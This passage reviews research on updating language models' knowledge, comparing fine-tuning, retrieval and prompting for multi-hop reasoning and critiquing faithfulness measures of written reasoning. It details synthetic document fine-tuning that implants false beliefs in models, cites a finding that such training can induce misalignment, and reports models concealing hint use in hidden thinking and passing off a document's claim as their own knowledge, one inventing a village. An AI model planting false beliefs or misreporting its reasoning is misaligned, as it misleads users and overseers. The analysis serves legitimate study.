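To find out why, Shi looked at the model's internal state at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by a name. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, this state was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38% afterwards. The fine-tuned model could name Japan when asked, but the state it carried into the next hop was usually still closer to the old country.

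Shi then replaced that state with the original model's representation of the new country. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Inserting the representation of the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The model could therefore complete the second hop once it had the right representation of the country.

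LEGIBLE, Shi's own method, trains the model to produce a better starting point. To the usual training loss it adds

*L*ᵣₑₐ𝒹 = ‖*h*ₜ(*d*(*s*)) − *e*ₜ(*o*)‖² / ‖*e*ₜ(*o*)‖².

Here *d*(*s*) is a phrase describing the bridge entity through the subject *s*, and *h*ₜ is the model's state at the end of that phrase in layer *t*. The target *e*ₜ(*o*) is the original model's state when it processes the new entity *o* in the sentence "This is about *o*". The loss falls as the two states become more alike. Another term keeps the states for a few other subjects from changing. The training includes no multi-hop questions.

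This resembles the objectives that failed for Balesni and colleagues but uses a different target. When Shi kept everything else the same, the models scored 25% to 27% with the vector for the word as input, but only 22% to 23% with the vector for producing the word.

The old fact seems to contribute to the failure, since the model's internal states often stay closer to the old entity. But fine-tuning also causes trouble without a conflict. Shi reran the test with fictional people and real things, where there is no old fact. After plain fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B answered 17% of those questions correctly, compared with 67% when the question named the real thing. LEGIBLE raised the 17% to 49%. The two tests are too different to show how much a conflict adds, partly because the test with fictional people taught 20 facts at once.

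Plain fine-tuning seemed to work much better when the changed fact came last in the chain, with 81% to 89% of answers correct. This may partly be because the models repeated the new answer indiscriminately, as with the redundant edits in GPT-J. After fine-tuning, the models still correctly recalled only 26% to 42% of the similar facts they had known about other subjects. When the changed fact came first, between a quarter and just over half of the wrong answers after plain fine-tuning or CaKE were the bridge entity itself.

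### Implanting a fact with thousands of documents

These experiments trained models on a few short statements of each fact. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used far more text, in a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. The researchers began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false statement was true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

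They implanted 24 statements, one at a time, in four groups:

| Group | Example | Does it contradict the model's training? |
|---|---|---|
| Events after training ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Earlier events | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes, but it is conceivable |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes, on closer inspection |
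| Obvious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes, it contradicts basic science |

The researchers tested whether models could apply a false statement they had learned, as well as repeat it. One model learned that cakes bake at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The last task is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation with several steps. The oven temperature affects how long the ovens last, which affects the cost of maintaining them. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false statement or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

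Llama used the implanted statements in most of these tasks, but it used obviously false ones much less in the practical tasks. Putting a persuasive description in the prompt worked about as well. Editing the model's weights with AlphaEdit did not work as well, even though the researchers broke each description into many single facts.

Fine-tuning worked clearly better than prompting when the researchers challenged the model. The prompted model often abandoned false statements when it was told to reason from first principles or when another model argued against them. The fine-tuned model usually kept them, except for some that were obviously wrong. The model trained on the inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

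Reasoning for longer didn't reliably undo the training either. When Qwen3-32B was given up to 1,200 tokens to reason and told to look for contradictions, it changed its position while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. This persistence is useful for updating a model, but a mistaken update would be just as persistent.

The variety of the documents mattered more than their apparent credibility. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. This hardly affected how models did on direct questions about the implanted statement, but on questions about its consequences, models trained on varied documents did much better than those trained on paraphrases of one description.

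This is the best evidence here that the fine-tuning recipe affects later reasoning, but some documents may have spelled out consequences that the tests asked about, because the original descriptions included possible consequences of the false statement. A model could then recall a consequence instead of working it out. CaKE's practice questions had a similar effect. The models could also write out their reasoning, so the tests don't show whether varied documents would help when a model answers directly.

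The method is also expensive for a single fact. The documents contained about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate with the model the researchers mostly used. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this cost by training a single model to treat any statement in a marked part of the prompt as its own knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false statements, and put before each document the statement it treated as true.

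On simple questions about statements it hadn't trained on, the model's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training statements and 0.86 with 10,000. On causal questions and Fermi estimates, it came close to models trained separately on each statement, except on statements about events after its training ended. Its new beliefs were easier to reverse under pressure than those of the separately trained models.

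The belief rate counts an answer only if the model uses the statement without mentioning that it came from the prompt. The original model usually named the source when it used the statement, so its low score doesn't mean that it couldn't reason from it. Naming the source would be better for most users, since they can then see what the answer depends on.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model on facts that contradict its knowledge can also induce misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. This happened even with 12 realistic facts about which the model had a strong prior view. The paper notes that a model can't tell a true update from a false fact if the update contradicts what it learned before. But the training data in the main test also told the model never to acknowledge that the supplied outcome was false, which an ordinary update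 wouldn't do. Describing a coherent world in which the outcome was true changed the degree of misalignment.

### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval and prompting

In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with retrieval in three models whose training had ended before 2024. They tested the models on over 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events in 2024. Unsupervised fine-tuning trained the models on text about the events, while supervised fine-tuning trained them on questions and answers. Guessing among the four choices would score 25%.

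| Model | No new facts | Retrieval | Unsupervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

Training on the text alone helped only a little, as did light fine-tuning in TRACK. Yang and colleagues found the same ranking on QASC, a set of science questions, where unsupervised fine-tuning changed scores by at most about two percentage points.

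The lead for supervised fine-tuning is hard to interpret. Two language models wrote the questions about 2024 from the same short passages. The researchers trained on one model's questions and tested on the other's, so many test questions probably covered facts already in the training questions. The fine-tuned models also had a special output layer for choosing among the options, while the models with retrieval used an ordinary prompt. The scores show that training on questions about the same events works well, but not that a model can work out the unstated consequences of a new fact.

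Answering the questions may not require much combining of facts either. Each question came from a passage of only 200 tokens, so a single retrieved passage could contain every fact the model needed. Most of the events were also new to the models, so the comparison provides little evidence about overriding old knowledge.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) matched the information more carefully by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, the same material either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. For the largest sets, however, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt. Most of the material used nonsense words, so it did not contradict anything in the model's training.

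In one test, the model was given facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In another, it had to combine two statements, such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon". It did better in both tests when the facts were in the prompt than when it had been fine-tuned on them. The gap was largest for descriptions of fictional celebrities, where the model had to go from the description back to the name. It was right nearly every time with the descriptions in the prompt, but almost always wrong after ordinary fine-tuning, because it chose names that had appeared as answers during training.

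The gap largely closed when the researchers had a language model draw inferences from the training material and added them to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then sometimes did better than putting the material in the prompt. With this method, part of the reasoning happens at training time instead of when the question is asked. It works best when the added inferences cover what users will later ask, but nobody can list every consequence of a real update in advance.

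## Which step fails, and what follows

Most of the scores so far count only final answers, so they don't show which reasoning step failed. Feng and colleagues looked for the failed step in models' reasoning on TRACK prompts that had the missing facts appended. As before, GPT-5-mini judged which required facts the written reasoning contained.

### The first missing fact and the ones after it

A direct failure is the first required fact missing from the reasoning. Any required facts missing after it are propagated failures. Suppose a model is told that Starmer is prime minister but reasons as if Sunak still were. The missing fact about who is prime minister is the direct failure. The facts about Starmer's marriage and his wife's birthplace are then missing too, and these are propagated failures. If the model names Sunak first and then corrects itself, the judge counts the fact about Starmer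 as present.

Averaged over all models, direct failures made up 7.9% to 14.6% of the required facts, depending on the question set. Propagated failures made up 7.6% to 32.2% and were most common on Wikidata. Feng and colleagues call propagation the main failure mode.

The shares of direct and propagated failures are hard to compare because a question can have only one direct failure but several propagated ones. If a model went wrong at the first step of every four-step question and never recovered, 25% of the facts would be direct failures and 75% propagated. Every propagated failure follows a direct one, so a larger share of propagated failures doesn't mean that later steps are harder.

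The Wikidata averages also depend heavily on the three Llama-3.2 models, which did not measurably improve when the facts were appended. Their reasoning contained every required fact in only 1.0% to 13.2% of questions, compared with 71.5% to 87.2% for the Qwen-3 models and GPT-4.1-mini. By these scores, the Llama models account for more than three quarters of the Wikidata questions where the reasoning lacked a required fact. If a technical fault kept the appended facts from reaching these models, the averages mostly reflect that fault.

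Feng and colleagues also labeled errors "propagated" by their position, so the label doesn't show that the first mistake caused the later ones. They didn't correct the first mistake to see whether the later facts then appeared. On Wikidata a causal link is likely, since each lookup starts from the previous answer. In code, a model may misuse two unrelated library functions for separate reasons. In mathematics, steps may be missing just because the model used a different method.

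Direct failures also occurred on facts the model had given correctly when asked separately. The prompt doesn't repeat these facts, so the model has to recall them partway through the chain. Some of these failures may be real lapses, especially since the test of whether the model knew a fact was lenient. In other cases, the model may have used the fact without writing it down.

### How small error rates add up

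A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will often fail a longer chain. With four steps and independent errors, the chance of getting them all right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

With six steps, it falls to about 53%. The calculation also works in reverse. Qwen-3 4B's reasoning contained every required fact in 82.6% of Wikidata questions, which corresponds to about 95% per fact at the set's average of four facts per question.

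However, errors may not be independent, so a model with 90% accuracy at each of four steps could get anywhere from 60% to 90% of the chains right. It gets 90% right if its mistakes at all four steps fall on the same questions, perhaps because those questions concern obscure people, and 60% if no two mistakes fall on the same question.

It matters how the experimenter measured the 90%. If it is the success rate of a step when all earlier steps were right, multiplying gives exactly 66%, and independence is not required:

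*P*(all right) = *P*(1) × *P*(2 | 1) × *P*(3 | 1, 2) × *P*(4 | 1, 2, 3).

Here *P*(2 | 1) is the chance of getting step 2 right after getting step 1 right. TRACK's first stage doesn't measure this, because it tests each fact separately. Multiplying its results could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a model completes the chain. Compounding would also make performance decline as chains get longer, as in CRiT-QA, though false trails could cause that too.

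### Mistakes that carry forward

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026) provides direct evidence that models keep a wrong conclusion once they have written it. The study used two-hop questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and added a second version of each question's supporting paragraphs with a different answer. A model reasoned from one version, then received the other and gave its final answer. In one example, Gemma4-E4B reasoned from a passage with an altered birthplace for Jimmy Fallon, then received the original passage.

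The researchers asked for the final answer in two ways. In one, the model continued directly from its earlier reasoning. In the other, a new request contained the question, the earlier reasoning and then the current paragraphs. These are the percentages of answers that followed the current paragraphs:

| Model | HotpotQA, continuing | HotpotQA, new request | MuSiQue, continuing | MuSiQue, new request |
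|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 24.0 | 78.0 | 11.8 | 62.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B (2026) | 13.6 | 74.2 | 9.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B (2025) | 14.1 | 60.1 | 10.7 | 40.7 |

When the models continued from their earlier reasoning, they repeated its outdated conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of cases. Larger models did only a little better. Across four sizes of Qwen3 tested on the same HotpotQA questions, the share of answers that followed the current paragraphs rose from 8.7% for the 4B model to 21.4% for the 32B model.

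The new request put the paragraphs last, and this change of order explained most of the improvement in two of the three models. Those two models may partly be following whichever text came last. Adding irrelevant paragraphs weakened the effect. With them, gpt-oss-20b followed the current evidence in 41.3% of the MuSiQue conflicts, down from 62.1%.

In these tests, the outdated conclusion was the answer to the whole question. The tests show that a written conclusion is hard to change, but they don't directly measure how a wrong bridge entity affects the next hop.

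The timing of the evidence also mattered. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-8B scored 35.0% by exact match when given all the paragraphs. Removing the irrelevant ones raised this to 39.5% if done just before the final answer, and to 47.0% if done before the model started reasoning. Li and colleagues also found that having the model reason again from the current paragraphs corrected most conflicts, but telling it to verify its old reasoning did not. In TRACK, the models see the appended facts before they start reasoning, so late evidence can't explain their failures.

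### Wrong answers after using every fact

A model can also use all the required facts and still answer wrongly. Dividing TRACK's Holistic Pass score by its Full Knowledge Entailment score shows how often a model whose reasoning contained every fact went on to answer correctly. These are the results with the facts appended:

| Model | Wikidata | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 99% | 35% | 72% |
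| Qwen-3 1.7B | 96% | 31% | 74% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 97% | 40% | 85% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 98% | 44% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99% | 51% | 99% |
| o4-mini, longer thinking | 100% | 53% | 100% |

On Wikidata, Qwen-3 4B used every fact in 82.6% of questions, and in 80.5% it both used every fact and answered correctly. When it used every fact, then, it was correct 97% of the time. Such a high rate is almost guaranteed here because the last fact in each chain contains the answer.

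The results differ for code, where o4-mini's scores are 40.6% and 77.0%. Nearly half of the programs that used the required functions properly therefore still failed. The judge checks only whether the program calls each function with valid arguments.

These failures probably have little to do with knowledge conflicts, since supplying new facts barely changed how often programs with every required function were correct. For GPT-4.1-mini, 50% of these programs were correct without the facts and 51% with them. For Qwen-3 4B, the shares were 41% and 40%. Feng and colleagues are right that using the facts doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, but in code the failures seem to reflect the ordinary difficulty of programming.

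### Right answers from wrong chains

A model can also reach the right answer from a wrong intermediate step. If it reasons from an outdated office-holder, it still gives the right birthplace for the office-holder's spouse when the former and current office-holders' spouses were born in the same city. It is also very unlikely to get a prime minister's citizenship wrong, because the former and current prime ministers are normally citizens of the same country.

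The gap between correct answers and complete reasoning can be large. Without new facts, Llama-3.2 11B answered 32.6% of the Wikidata questions correctly, but its reasoning contained every required fact in only 12.9%. The gap was about the same with the facts appended. In both cases, about six in ten of its correct answers came with reasoning that lacked at least one required fact.

Feng and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers by coincidence, and that new information can't reliably steer them. The gap alone doesn't establish this. The model could have guessed, as the prompt encouraged, recalled the final answer directly, or followed the right chain but left a step out of its reply. GPT-4.1-mini answered 93.7% of the questions correctly when the facts were appended, yet about a quarter of those correct answers also lacked a full written chain. A model this accurate probably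 didn't reach so many of them through outdated facts.

An experimenter could separate these cases by working out the answer that the outdated fact leads to and dropping every question where that answer matches the current one. Hop-wise accuracy, which also checks the intermediate answers, would help too.

### How reliable the faithfulness score is

Feng and colleagues use Full Knowledge Entailment as a measure of faithfulness, meaning how well the reasoning uses the required facts. The mathematics results give reason to doubt it. They compare plain appending with longer thinking, where o4-mini stands in for GPT-4.1-mini:

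| Model | Correct answers, appended | Correct answers, longer thinking | All facts present, appended | All facts present, longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 57.6% | 75.6% | 66.8% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 74.2% | 87.5% | 72.9% | 43.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 87.0% | 82.2% | 71.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini / o4-mini | 98.7% | 98.7% | 87.2% | 87.3% |

With longer thinking, the smallest Qwen-3 model gave the right answer to 68.5% of the problems without the judge finding every required step.

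What this means depends on which text the judge read. A model with longer thinking produces a thinking text before its final reply. For code, the judge read only the finished program. For Wikidata and mathematics, Feng and colleagues write that it read the "generated reasoning steps", but don't specify whether these included the thinking text.

If the judge read only the final reply, the score may be low just because the reply was short. If the judge also read the thinking text, either the model often solved the problem without the listed steps, perhaps by another method, or the judge overlooked them.

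It's unclear from the scores whether the judge saw only the reply or the thinking text as well. The 1.7B model's results fit a judge that saw only the reply, because it's hard to see how a longer text would contain so many fewer of the steps. The 8B model's results better fit a judge that also saw the thinking text. With longer thinking, 11% of its responses contained every fact but had a wrong answer, up from about 1%. Some of these responses may have reached the 8,192-token limit after the necessary steps but before the final answer, in which case the judge could have found the steps only in the thinking text.

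Until this is clear, the fall from 66.8% to 19.3% isn't good evidence that longer thinking makes a model less faithful. Comparisons between models that don't use longer thinking are safer, and the share of correct answers doesn't have this problem.

The judge may also make mistakes. Feng and colleagues had a doctoral student check the AI ratings of whether the test's facts were true and necessary, but report no human check of the judgements about the models' reasoning. In mathematics, the raters were told to ignore alternative methods, so a "necessary" step is necessary only for the published solution.

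The judge's prompt for code contains a faulty example. It labels a program as misusing a pandas function because of a setting called "datatype", which doesn't exist, but the program shown uses the valid setting "dtype". A judge that learned from this example could reject valid code.

### Whether written reasoning shows which facts a model used

Even a perfect judge could only confirm that a fact appears in the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates two requirements. Reasoning is sufficient if it contains the information needed for the answer, and necessary if the model depends on it. A model could write a complete chain and still take its answer directly from the question. Full Knowledge Entailment tests something close to sufficiency, but it can't test necessity.

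Testing whether a model needs its written reasoning requires changing that reasoning to see whether the answer changes. In another part of their study, Li and colleagues replaced the correct answer in the reasoning with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. The four sizes of Qwen3 clearly depended on what they had written, since between 39.9% and 63.6% of previously correct answers became wrong even though all the evidence was still in the prompt.

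Removing the reasoning can also show that a model depends on it, but not what the model will do when the reasoning conflicts with the evidence. When the two agreed, removing the reasoning lowered the models' accuracy by similar amounts whether they continued from it or received a new request. But when the two disagreed, the new request made the models follow the evidence far more often than continuing from the reasoning did.

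How much a model depends on its written steps probably varies with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and other work in which models keep writing long after settling on an answer. A written chain should therefore be better evidence of how the model reached its answer on a four-hop question that it can't answer directly than on a question about an official language that it could guess. A convincing explanation isn't reliable evidence of this either, since *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that a model's internal reliance on its reasoning steps is only weakly related to how well people think those steps support the answer.

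It also matters whether a reader sees the thinking text or only the reply. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched both texts for words related to the hint:

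| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Neither text | 11.8% |
| Final reply only | 0.5% |

The thinking-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. A judge that read only the replies would treat these two models very differently, even if both had described the hint in their thinking.

Length explains some of this difference. The thinking texts usually ran to thousands of tokens, while many replies were a single letter. Words such as "source" and "pattern" can also appear in a long text without referring to a hint. Young cites a companion study in which the choice of classifier alone changed faithfulness scores by up to 30 percentage points, so the exact percentages should be read with caution. But the result still shows that a score can depend heavily on which text the judge reads.

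*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) studied actual knowledge conflicts rather than hints added by a researcher. It used 200 single-fact questions, documents with false answers, and eight model set-ups, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without its thinking mode. In 71 cases, a model answering the same question followed the document under one instruction and resisted it under another. The explanations for these opposite answers were nearly as similar as explanations for matching answers (similarity scores of 0.784 and 0.817), while explanations for unrelated questions scored 0.140.

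One question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the document listed as a politician. In both replies, Claude described Seki as a Japanese astronomer who helped discover a comet in 1965 and also taught guitar, but it accepted the document's claim in one reply and rejected it in the other.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that the argument in such replies is the wrong thing to monitor, but the method makes the explanations look more similar than they are. Before comparing them, it removes phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which are the most likely to explain why the model chose one source over the other. The remaining text mostly describes the person, and there is no reason for that description to change with the decision.

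The study's other results are more useful for judging which source a model followed. In the three set-ups with visible thinking, the thinking text differed more between opposite decisions than the final explanation did, though mainly for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models that followed the false document sometimes presented its claim as their own knowledge. The rate was 3.6% for DeepSeek R1 and 15.2% for Llama 4 Maverick, but about 40% of flagged cases were false alarms. In one reply, Llama made up a Nebraska village called The Hague to support a document that placed The Hague in Douglas County. A judge that checked only whether the explanation contained the document's claim would have counted that reply as faithful.
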